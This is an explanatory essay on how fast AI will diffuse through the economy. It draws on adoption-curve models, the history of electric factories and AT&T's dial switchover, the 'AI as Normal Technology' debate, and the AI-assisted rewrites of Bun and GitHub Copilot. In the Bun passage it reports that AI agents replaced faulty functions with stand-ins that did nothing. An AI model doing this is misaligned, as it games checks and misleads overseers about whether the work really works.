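# Whether a Shortage of Trainers and Advisers Will Slow AI's Economic Impact

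## Diffusion, extension services and adoption lags

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy after it becomes available, which usually takes years and sometimes decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now going through this process, and there is a wide gap between what the best systems can do in tests and their effect on the economy so far.

AI agents, which are programs that work through many-step tasks without a person directing each step, now finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Their ability is usually measured by "time horizon", which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the testing organisation METR, defines as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that an agent completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported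 a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Measured effects on the whole economy, however, are still small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

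A shortage of people who can teach firms, farms and clinics to use AI, and the years those organisations need to reorganise around it, may limit how fast AI changes the economy. Whether they do will affect how suddenly the changes arrive and how long governments have to prepare.

Some people expect the speed of AI's spread to depend on organisations and their advisers, as it did with earlier technologies. Others expect AI to spread far faster than any technology before it. A third group doubts the returns and thinks firms hold back mostly because AI is not yet profitable, in which case more advice would change little.

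Part of the gap may come from the tests. METR warns against treating a time horizon as a measure of the jobs AI could take over. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a computer can check. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The time horizon is also based on the hours a human expert new to the project would need, not an employee who knows the customers and the history of the code. An agent with a 12-hour time horizon could therefore still need a good deal of help before it is useful in an ordinary office.

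### The terms

Contactless payment is a case of diffusion. Banks issue the cards, a few shops install readers, and years later most shops have one. The *adoption lag* is the time between a technology becoming available and a given user, or a given share of users, using it. If shops could first buy readers in 2012, a bakery that installs one in 2020 has an adoption lag of eight years. If half the shops in town have a reader by 2017, the lag for half the shops is five years.

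*Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?*, a working paper on mainframe computers between 1968 and 1983, found that the average computer in use trailed the best by at most six to seven years and improved just as quickly. Yet the gains in users' economic performance came long after the advances in computing, and the paper found little evidence that the slow spread of new hardware explained the delay. Users evidently took time to benefit from the computers after buying them.

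*Breadth of use* is how many people or firms use a technology at all, and *depth of use* is how much of their work they do with it. If every household on a street owns a bread machine but bakes one loaf a year, breadth is complete but depth is almost zero, and the local baker loses few sales. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), describes AI adoption among American businesses as growing rapidly, while most firms use it lightly or not at all. Breadth and depth can lag by very different amounts for the same technology, so a forecast of when firms will adopt AI means little unless the forecaster specifies which one it concerns.

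An *intermediary* is a person or organisation that helps others adopt a technology, such as a consultant who sets up accounting software for a builder. An *extension service* is an organisation that sends advisers to teach new methods to farmers, clinics or firms. The best-known extension services are agricultural. Their agents visit villages and show farmers, for example, how far apart to plant maize or when to spread fertiliser. According to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*, most countries have one agent for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers. An agent who made four farm visits a day, 250 days a year, could visit each farmer only once every one to two years.

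*Organisational learning* is how a firm finds out where a technology helps and changes its jobs, routines and systems to suit. Suppose a restaurant replaces its paper order pads with tablets. Orders now reach the kitchen as soon as guests place them, and the cooks fall behind at busy times. After some bad evenings, the owner moves one person from serving to cooking. The owner could not have learned to do this from the tablet's manual, because the answer depended on that kitchen.

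The sociologist Paul Attewell's *Technology Diffusion and Organizational Learning* (1992) uses the spread of business computing in the United States to argue that firms put off running a complex technology themselves until they have enough skill to make it work. The dominant explanation at the time was that firms adopt late because they hear about an invention late. In Attewell's theory, new institutions grow up in response to the lack of know-how, and at first most firms buy the technology as a service. As the knowledge barriers fall, diffusion speeds up and firms bring the work in-house. Intermediaries matter a great deal in this theory because skill spreads less easily than news.

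These lags affect *takeoff speed*, which is how quickly AI goes from being useful to transforming the economy or its own development. They also affect the *policy window*, the period in which governments can still shape a technology's effects, before its use is widespread and hard to change.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it enters widely used products and workflows, and when it begins to affect productivity, jobs or security at scale. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. The RAND researchers do not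 assume that AI will take as long, because software reaches users almost instantly over the internet and a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment.

### The S-shaped curve

Plot the share of users who have adopted a technology against time, and the line usually looks like a stretched letter S. It creeps along near zero, climbs steeply, and flattens as the last users come in. Geroski (1999), in *Models of Technology Diffusion*, a survey of the economic literature, treats this shape as the dominant fact that theories of diffusion have to explain. The simplest formula for it is the logistic function:

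p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here p(t) is the share of potential users, from 0 to 1, who have adopted by time t, exp is the exponential function, and t0 is the date when half of them have adopted. The steepness of the adoption curve depends on r. While adopters are few, their number grows at a rate of about r a year, so r = 0.5 means that it doubles roughly every 1.4 years.

The formula gives a handy measure of how long diffusion takes. Rearranging it shows that the odds of adoption, p/(1 − p), equal exp(r(t − t0)). At 10% adoption the odds are 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. At 90% they are 0.9/0.1, or 9. Going from 10% to 90% therefore multiplies the odds by 81. Since the odds grow by a factor of exp(rT) over a period of T years, exp(rT) must equal 81, and

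T = ln(81)/r ≈ 4.39/r.

With r = 0.5 a year, this comes to about 8.8 years. Going from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, so it takes ln(11)/r.

| r (per year) | Doubling time while adopters are few | From 1% to 10% | From 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.8 years | 9.6 years | 17.6 years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 4.8 years | 8.8 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 2.4 years | 4.4 years |
| 2 | 0.35 years | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |

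A technology whose users double every 17 months still takes nearly five years to get from 1% of potential users to 10%. Slow early adoption is therefore weak evidence that a technology will stay marginal.

They are also weak evidence that it will not. The formula assumes that everyone adopts in the end, and many technologies stop well short. Multiplying the right-hand side by a ceiling K, the share of users who will ever adopt, fixes this, but early data barely constrain K. Far below the ceiling, the curve is nearly exponential, so a low ceiling with an early midpoint fits the same points about as well as a high ceiling with a late one. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons, which have shown no sign of slowing. When the data cover only the left side of the S, tiny differences in them produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

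### One curve, several causes

The logistic curve describes the pattern of adoption but doesn't explain its cause. Geroski notes that many processes can produce an S-curve. At least three of them matter for AI.

The textbook explanation for the S-shaped adoption curve is slow learning. In what economists call the epidemic model, people adopt after they meet someone who already has. New adoptions in any month therefore depend on how many people have adopted and how many have not. Both numbers are large only in the middle of the process, so the curve is steep there and flat at the ends. If p is the share of people who have adopted, it grows at the rate r·p(1 − p), where r is a constant, and the solution to that equation is the logistic function.

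Scarce advisers can give the same equation. Imagine that no firm can adopt without an adviser, and that advisers are people who learned the trade inside firms already using the technology. The supply of advisers then grows with p, each of them finds it harder to locate a new client as 1 − p shrinks, and r becomes the number of firms that the advisers from one adopting firm can bring on in a year. (A fixed corps of advisers working at a constant rate would give a straight line.)

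In the probit model, adoption follows an S-curve even though firms already know all about the technology. Firms differ in how much they would gain from it, and those with low returns wait for the price to fall. Suppose the gains are normally distributed, with a mean of £10,000 a year and a standard deviation of £4,000. The tool costs £20,000 a year at launch and £2,000 less each year after that. Fewer than one firm in a hundred buys at the start. Half have bought by the fifth year, when the price has fallen to £10,000, and nearly all have by the tenth. Adoption takes about five years to rise from 10% to 90%, and sending out trainers would shorten that time only if the training raised the gains.

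Some causes of slow adoption can be identified from the shape of the adoption curve. Young (2016), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, first considers people who simply delay, each non-adopter having a fixed chance of adopting in any month. Adoption is then fastest at the start and slows from there, whatever the mix of quick and slow people, so delay alone never produces an S-shaped curve. Under contagion, people adopt on contact with an adopter. If some also hear of the technology from outside the group, adoption cannot accelerate once half the population has it. Adoption can still accelerate after that point under social learning, where people wait until they have seen enough evidence from earlier adopters that the technology is worth having.

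This test is hard to use on AI. Young plots two curves, one that contagion could produce and one that it could not, and they look almost identical. Telling them apart takes detailed data on how adoption speeds up and slows down, but agents capable of day-long tasks have existed for less than a year. Young calls such analysis "certainly no substitute for having good micro-level data", meaning data on individual adopters.

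People who hold the three views can look at the same data and disagree. Someone who thinks organisations set the pace would read the finding that most American firms use AI lightly as the start of a long, shallow curve, with r held down by missing know-how. Someone who expects rapid diffusion would read it as the start of a steep one. A sceptic about returns may see a technology already near a low ceiling, or one whose costs must fall further before most firms have reason to adopt it. The most useful difference between the views is in what they predict would happen if advice became plentiful. Adoption should jump if know-how is what firms lack, but barely move if the technology does not pay.

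Comparing places with and without advisers does not show whether advisers speed adoption, because advisers tend to go where roads are good and farmers or managers are already keen. In a randomised trial, researchers draw lots to decide which farmers, clinics or firms receive help, so that the two groups are alike on average in every other respect. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the help caused the difference.

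## The view that organisations and their advisers will set the pace

The best-known case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet and predict that it will transform the economy over decades. They use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, whose effects came gradually because people and institutions took time to change.

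In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in a guide for their newsletter, which they had just renamed AI as Normal Technology. Some readers had found the thesis more convincing after OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they had misunderstood it. The thesis concerns what happens after a model exists, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against it.

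### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path of a technology into four stages. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the things that slow it down.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a product improves people's work | Products are less reliable than the models' abilities suggest, and the last stretch of development is hard |
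| Early use | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A good AI method can still lead to a poor product. AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's work is different from answering exam questions. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' review of the essay, quotes the essay's example of a tool from the health-software company Epic that was meant to warn doctors of sepsis. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

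Early use is slow because people learn by trying. A bookkeeper using a tool that reads invoices has to find out which suppliers' invoices it misreads, and that may take several month-ends. Where mistakes are dangerous, users also wait for a track record, which builds up slowly while there are few users.

Adaptation needs many people to change together. If the bookkeeper's firm wants the tool to approve payments, it has to decide who is responsible for a wrong one, and its auditors have to accept that decision. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this stage the least predictable. They cite air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain.

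The stages also feed back into each other. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars have been in development for about 20 years because engineers had to test each version on real roads before they could improve it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of AI's progress to resemble that of the cars. Much of an organisation's knowledge exists only in its employees' heads, so no model can learn it by reading.

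### Why better models would not remove the barriers

On this view, most limits on AI's economic effects lie outside the technology. Even a model that improved its own design would still be subject to the same licensing laws and hospital committees, and would be used by staff with the same habits.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI tends to speed up tasks that were not the main cause of delay. Earlier software has already saved much of the time that software can save, and regulation or other outside constraints often slow the work that remains. Suppose planning permission for a warehouse takes 100 days, of which the builder spends five writing the application. An AI that writes the application instantly cuts the wait to 95 days, and a far better AI would not shorten it further.

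In some fields, competition may cancel out the gains. If lawyers on both sides use AI to produce twice as many documents, both have worked faster but their clients are no better off. Justin Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan applied the framework to law in "AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper", published in AI as Normal Technology in February 2026.

Advisers can help with only some of these barriers. OpenAI now sends forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's organisation, to firms such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they help farmers get personalised advice on applying pesticide. Narayanan and Kapoor place this work in the early-use stage. Advisers can help people learn to use AI faster, but they cannot change licensing laws. Organisations could therefore set the pace of AI's spread even if advisers were plentiful.

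The argument also depends on AI being unable to do much of the adapting itself. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that a sufficiently flexible AI could fit itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies made firms reshape the job. It adds that start-ups willing to reorganise immediately could take customers from slower firms, which would speed up diffusion even if no older organisation changed.

### Deployment is not diffusion

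Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion", in answer to people who often cite how many have access to AI as evidence that it is spreading at record speed. A company deploys a new capability by putting it into a product, and a popular chatbot can bring it to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day.

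They especially criticise a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram, Netflix or Spotify. Social networks like Instagram start slowly because they are little use until people's friends have joined. Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix launched with a limited catalogue and charged a subscription. A year after reaching 100 million users, ChatGPT had apparently only doubled that number. Two months is also far too short for anyone to have reorganised their work.

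Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI feels different, and explain why. In the 1990s most people heard of the internet years before they could afford a computer, and many had practised using one at work or at a friend's house by the time they bought their own. Now a new capability reaches everyone on the same day, so people must keep deciding whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster and made it feel dramatically faster.

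Two readers of the guide in AI as Normal Technology disputed the evidence. One pointed out that most people ask chatbots things like how to fix a bicycle chain or word a polite email, which don't require a thinking model. The objection is fair, because the 1% figure does not separate users who have yet to learn what thinking models can do from those who don't need them. The other reader, whose group had just published an analysis of AI adoption with the research organisation Epoch AI, noted that AI revenues had grown at some of the fastest rates ever and thought the guide probably underestimated diffusion.

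### How factories went electric

The usual historical evidence for slow adaptation is the electric factory. The economic historian Paul David used it in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer" to argue that economists could learn about information technology from the history of electricity. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet in 1900 there was little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

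Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used the accounts of engineers and factory owners to describe what happened on the factory floor. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and overhead belts turned all day, however few machines were working, and a broken shaft stopped a whole room.

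Manufacturers probably began driving machines with electricity in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms, and the mill arranged the work on the floor as before.

During the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 of these motors. A manager could stop one department while the rest kept running, and factories typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

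Then manufacturers began to give each machine its own motor. This was expensive, because each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest load, and a factory could need five to seven times as much motor capacity as before. But it removed the shafts, so owners could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machines and number of workers.

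In the 1890s most engineers advised against giving any but the largest machines their own electric motors, and one was still defending shared motors in 1926. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. If the first and last of these figures lie on a logistic curve, its growth rate r is about 0.14 a year, and the share takes about 31 years to rise from 10% to 90%. Output per hour worked grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the surge after the First World War to a new kind of factory organised around electric power.

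Reorganisation was not the only cause of delay. *Gains from factory electrification*, a study of individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found that those near hydroelectric plants were more likely to electrify. The study concludes that the delays point to the importance of better power transmission and access to finance. Some factories were waiting for cheap electricity to reach them, but most users of AI don't face that wait because they can get it over the internet. The lesson that does apply to AI is that replacing one power source with another brought small savings, and the large gains came only when owners redesigned the factory.

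### Why AT&T took most of a century

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, took decades to automate its telephone exchanges, even though it had plenty of capital, skilled managers and its own equipment factory. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) set out to explain why in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*.

In 1889 Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented a machine that could connect calls without an operator. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. It replaced the last of its local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978.

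Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, a task that looks easy to automate. They also timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who did not know a number. Telephones, directories, prices and accounts were all designed for calls handled by an operator.

Part of the delay was technical. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s brought no real savings or improvement in service, and its machines did not match operators for speed and accuracy until about 1917. The company then had to change almost everything around the switchboard. It rewired exchanges and sometimes put up new buildings. It persuaded doubtful local managers, hired mechanics, and kept temporary operators on for the months before each switchover. Regulators had to approve any change in prices. Customers needed new telephones, and AT&T taught them to dial through newspaper notices, cinema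 advertisements and live demonstrations.

Telephone numbers were one obstacle to dial service. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but they couldn't dial a name when the dial had only numbers. AT&T solved this by putting letters next to the digits, so that callers could dial the first three characters of the exchange's name. Feigenbaum and Gross think that dial service may not have been possible without the letters.

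They also built a model of why a firm may leave one task to people even when the machine is cheap. Suppose each of a firm's n activities, such as billing, combines a task of its own with a task that all the activities share, such as connecting calls. With no machines and no other savings, each activity costs 1 per unit of output. Automating either of its two tasks saves α/2. Using the same method for both, whether people or machines, saves a further β, because the two fit together. The cost of each activity is then:

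- 1 − β with no automation
- 1 − α/2 if the firm automates only the shared task
- 1 − α − β if it automates everything.

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, these costs are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. Automating the shared task alone raises costs, so the firm would not adopt the machine even if it were free. Automating everything lowers costs, but the firm must pay for n + 1 machines.

Suppose the machines improve and α rises to 0.4. The costs become 0.85, 0.80 and 0.45, and automating the shared task alone pays if the savings cover the price of the machine. In this model, better technology helps firms overcome the organisational barrier, and Feigenbaum and Gross list it as one of two ways to do so, along with a growing market. This casts some doubt on the claim that better models will not remove the barriers. AT&T's experience suggests that ties between tasks raise the standard a machine has to meet, but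 that a good enough machine can still meet it.

After AT&T had learned how to switch a town over to dial service, it took several more decades to convert the rest of its system. Dial service reached 32% of the system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the remaining delay to differences in town size. A city exchange with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, while a town with 450 has about 100,000. Operators struggled in the city but coped well in the town, so a machine saved little there. Smaller places had to wait for cheaper machines or more subscribers.

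Other technologies spread quickly because they fitted into existing routines. Feigenbaum and Gross give the examples of hybrid seed corn, vaccines and antibiotics. They distinguish AI tools that fit into an existing process, such as fraud detection for payments, from AI that is worthwhile only when a firm builds a new system around it. A bank might therefore adopt an AI fraud check long before it lets AI run its lending, even if it trusts both equally.

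### How many firms could advisers reach?

AT&T worked out its method once and repeated it in town after town. A roofing firm with nine employees has no engineering department to work out a method, so it may depend on outside help. A simple calculation, using only illustrative round numbers, gives an idea of how long firms might wait for that help.

Suppose the United States has 6,000 AI advisers, and each works with one firm at a time for three months. Together they reach 24,000 firms a year. If there are 6 million firms with employees, reaching all of them would take 250 years. If 20,000 of those firms have 500 or more staff, the advisers could reach all of these in ten months.

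The number of advisers would presumably grow. If it doubled every year, they would reach a total of 24,000 × (2^N − 1) firms after N years, which passes 6 million after about eight years.

| Year | Advisers | Firms reached so far | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 24,000 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 24,000 | 168,000 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 96,000 | 744,000 | 12% |
| 7 | 384,000 | 3,048,000 | 51% |
| 8 | 768,000 | 6,120,000 | All |

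Nearly half the firms get their adviser in the eighth year, when the country needs 768,000 advisers. If the number of advisers doubles only every two years, reaching all the firms takes about 13 years.

A shortage would affect small firms first, because advisers would go to the firms that pay the highest fees. If an adviser costs $200,000 a year, a three-month engagement costs $50,000, which is $100 per employee for a firm of 500 and $5,000 per employee for a firm of ten. Large firms might also want many engagements each. If each of the 20,000 large firms took 20, they would occupy all 6,000 advisers for nearly 17 years. But because large firms employ so many more people each, AI could reach a large share of workers while most firms were still waiting for an adviser.

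The result depends heavily on how much help a small firm needs. If two days of advice were enough, an adviser working 240 days a year could help 120 firms, and the original 6,000 advisers would reach all 6 million in a little over eight years without growing in number. Some firms might need no adviser, because their accounting software would gain AI features in an ordinary update.

Even if small firms adopt AI late, that would not prove that advisers were scarce. AT&T had all the expertise it needed to automate its telephone exchanges, but it automated the smallest ones last because automating them brought the smallest gains.

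### Could anything refute the thesis?

One reader of the original essay in AI as Normal Technology, writing in German, asked what evidence would refute it if slow and fast diffusion, and small and large harms, could all count as normal. The reader also asked what would happen if AI reduced the organisational bottlenecks that the essay's argument depends on.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the first point in their guide in AI as Normal Technology. Their core claim is that a long chain of causes separates a more capable AI from its effects on society. They call this claim very weak and expect many readers to find it "almost tautological", but think it worth stating because people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, reject it. In their view, each side's worldview seems obvious to the people who hold it, which is why the two sides struggle to agree on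 a test. Narayanan made the same point to a reader who had found his claims about AI-run companies either obviously false or dependent on unstated assumptions, saying he had thought those claims were tautological.

They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the ability to keep improving its own design. If they are wrong, they expect to be completely wrong. They planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents, into an early-warning system for agents capable enough to transform a field. They wrote that once such agents exist, the claim that barriers outside the technology will slow its effects will face a much harder test.

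The essay also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are about what AI can do, so if either proved wrong, that would be weak evidence about how long a hospital takes to change its routines.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a description of AI today, a prediction and a prescription. No data can refute a prescription, and their causal claim is so broad that almost any evidence could fit it. The prediction that change will take decades is easier to test. It would be false if, by 2030, ordinary firms outside the software industry had reorganised around AI and their productivity had jumped. Shorter adoption lags with each generation of models would count against the claim that better models do not remove the barriers to adoption.

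## The view that AI will spread far faster than earlier technologies

People who expect AI to spread quickly often accept that factories took decades to adapt to electricity. They think AI is different because, unlike an electric motor, it can do much of the adapting itself. An AI agent can install software, convert old files and teach staff how to use the result.

Some of them go further and doubt that diffusion is much of an obstacle. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put that position to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in an interview in early 2026, and Amodei defended a more moderate one.

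### Is diffusion an excuse?

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel argued that "diffusion is cope that people say", using "cope" as slang for a comforting excuse. He said a new employee may need months to learn how a firm works, while an AI can read all its messages and documents in minutes. Copies of a model can also share what any one of them learns. An employer always risks a bad hire, but it can take on as many copies as it likes of a model it has already tested. Despite the trouble of hiring people, employers still pay them more than $50 trillion a year in wages. If AI could do the same work, Patel reasoned, firms would find it easier to take on than a person.

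This argument is about AI's ability and does not predict that today's AI will spread quickly. If firms are not giving a job to AI, Patel concludes that AI probably cannot do it yet. His own business fits this explanation. He had tried for years to build AI tools for tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript, and he rated the results about seven out of ten. He still hired people because he could not coach a model over several months as he would an employee.

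The comparison leaves out how much law and custom help anyone hiring a person. Contracts, insurance and professional licences already settle most questions about who is responsible when a bookkeeper pays the wrong supplier, but the first firm to let AI approve payments has to settle them for itself. Much of that work is done only once, so Patel's argument is stronger for a firm's tenth AI bookkeeper than for its first. Copying also carries a risk, because if a model misreads one supplier's invoices, every copy will misread them.

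### Fast, "but not infinitely fast"

Amodei replied that diffusion is real and that the limits of AI models do not fully explain it. He said the models' abilities are growing fast and that their spread through the economy is also fast but lags behind. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". He cited Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year.

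Amodei's main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Any developer can set it up easily, yet individual enthusiasts and start-ups adopt a new feature many months before a large food-sales company does. At the large company, lawyers have to review the purchase, security and compliance staff have to approve it, and someone has to set up access for everyone. The leaders have to be convinced that the tool is worth, say, $50 million, and then explain to managers two levels below how 3,000 developers will start using it. He also mentioned security permissions and old software that a firm must rewrite before the new tool will work.

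This example counts against Patel's argument. Both companies can buy the same product on the same day, so the product's ability cannot explain why the food company starts using it months later, unless that company's developers have much less to gain from it.

Amodei sells AI, which gives him a reason to predict fast adoption, so his spending plans are better evidence of what he believes than his predictions are. He guessed that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could exist within one or two years, but that trillions of dollars in revenue might take another one or two years, or possibly five. Anthropic has to order computing power a year or two ahead. If it ordered enough for revenue of $1 trillion a year and earned $800 billion, he said, it would go bankrupt. He therefore orders less than he would if he were sure that customers would come immediately.

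### How AI could remove its own barriers

As Sarma and colleagues present it, the case for rapid diffusion depends on AI systems far more capable than today's. Such systems might adapt to each organisation, solve the problems that hold up their own deployment and learn on the job. Competition between firms and between countries would add pressure to adopt them. If so, the history of earlier technologies would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

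A wholesaler that keeps its stock records in a 20-year-old program and wants an AI agent to reorder goods has to connect the program to the agent, correct the records, rewrite whatever no longer works and train its staff. Economists call this complementary investment, the spending on skills, data, software and reorganisation that a technology needs before it yields a return. The wholesaler probably employs nobody who can do most of this work. If AI can do it, the wholesaler no longer has to wait for a specialist or pay one. In the probit model, firms adopt a technology once the gains exceed the cost, so this saving would lead many small firms that could never have afforded an adviser to adopt AI.

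Narayanan and Kapoor doubted this in their original essay. They pointed out that social networks' recommendation systems run on machine learning but still need up to a million or so lines of handwritten code. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by the blogger oliviahelens, argues that this claim was out of date within a year. She notes that people at some companies now write very little code, and that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code.

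### Two code conversions

Two conversions of large programs in 2026 show how much of this technical work AI can now do.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved a program of 535,496 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. The program, Bun, runs JavaScript code, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote it in the language Zig, in which programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused leaks and crashes. He wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the code can run. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features.

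Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, which Claude wrote up as a guide. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy would write the Rust code, two more would look for faults in it, and a fourth would correct them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first draft took about two days. None of it worked at that point. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, and most of the remaining time was spent fixing them and getting Bun's tests to pass. Sumner had to step in when copies interfered with each other's work, and again when they replaced faulty functions with stand-ins that did nothing.

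Using AI would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Three engineers working for a year would have cost $900,000, assuming an illustrative $300,000 each. But Sumner would never have spent a year on the conversion. He writes that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the same kinds of bug forever. AI made the conversion cheaper and, more importantly, made it worth doing.

GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, converted the software that runs its Copilot coding agent into more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that engineer Stephen Toub led most of the work, with a team supporting him. The AI cost about $120,000, and the job took roughly three weeks of Toub's own time. The team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the conversion. In a passage that Downie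 (2026) quotes in *Making the migration affordable*, Toub estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers the popular story of one engineer, Toub, and his agents only narrowly true. Toub's teammates built the connections to other software and reviewed the work, though no person read all 800,000 lines.

### Why software is the easy case

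Both conversions took place inside software companies, and Bun belongs to Anthropic, which gave Sumner a model it had not yet released. Both teams could also check the result. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and GitHub ran its existing tests against the new code throughout. Engineer's Codex explains that agents can learn from an old program exactly what the new one should do, although they tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down.

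A million checks did not catch everything. Sumner's team found and fixed 19 faults that the conversion had introduced. One had cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached. Even a small program can contain many such details, as Downie found when he began moving his blogging software to a newer system in 2017. Old web addresses still had to work, and users still had to be able to log in with their existing passwords.

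*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* criticises a Microsoft job advertisement that set a target of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". The essay calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months, and warns that board members in government and finance would love to believe it. The advertised speed has held up well, as Bun's conversion ran at about 1.5 million lines a month. But a tax office whose old system has few tests could not check as easily whether the new version worked.

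Patel suggested to Amodei that AI progressed quickly in coding because the code serves as a written record of the project, and said he did not know how many other jobs have one. Amodei agreed that a model can learn from a codebase in one reading what might take a new engineer six months. For a job like editing Patel's videos, he expected a future AI to study past edits, read viewers' comments and question the staff. That would work only where people can put what they know into words. A shop assistant, for example, may know that a regular customer is about to complain without being able to explain how they know.

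### What people would still have to decide

Each obstacle on Amodei's list combines work that AI can do with a decision that someone in the firm has to make.

| Obstacle | What AI can do | What someone in the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| Old software blocks the new tool | Rewrite it | Ask for the change and accept the result |
| Security permissions | Work out which ones the tool needs | Grant them, and answer for any breach |
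| Legal review | Read the contract and flag doubtful clauses | Accept the remaining risk |
| A $50 million purchase | Write the business case | Commit the money |
| Starting 3,000 developers on the tool | Teach each of them | Change what managers expect of them |

How much faster adoption becomes depends on how much of the delay is technical work. If s is the share of the time that goes on technical work, and AI does that work k times faster, then the whole process speeds up by a factor of

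1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. In the earlier warehouse and planning permission example, s was 0.05, so even an AI that worked instantly would have sped things up by only about 5%.

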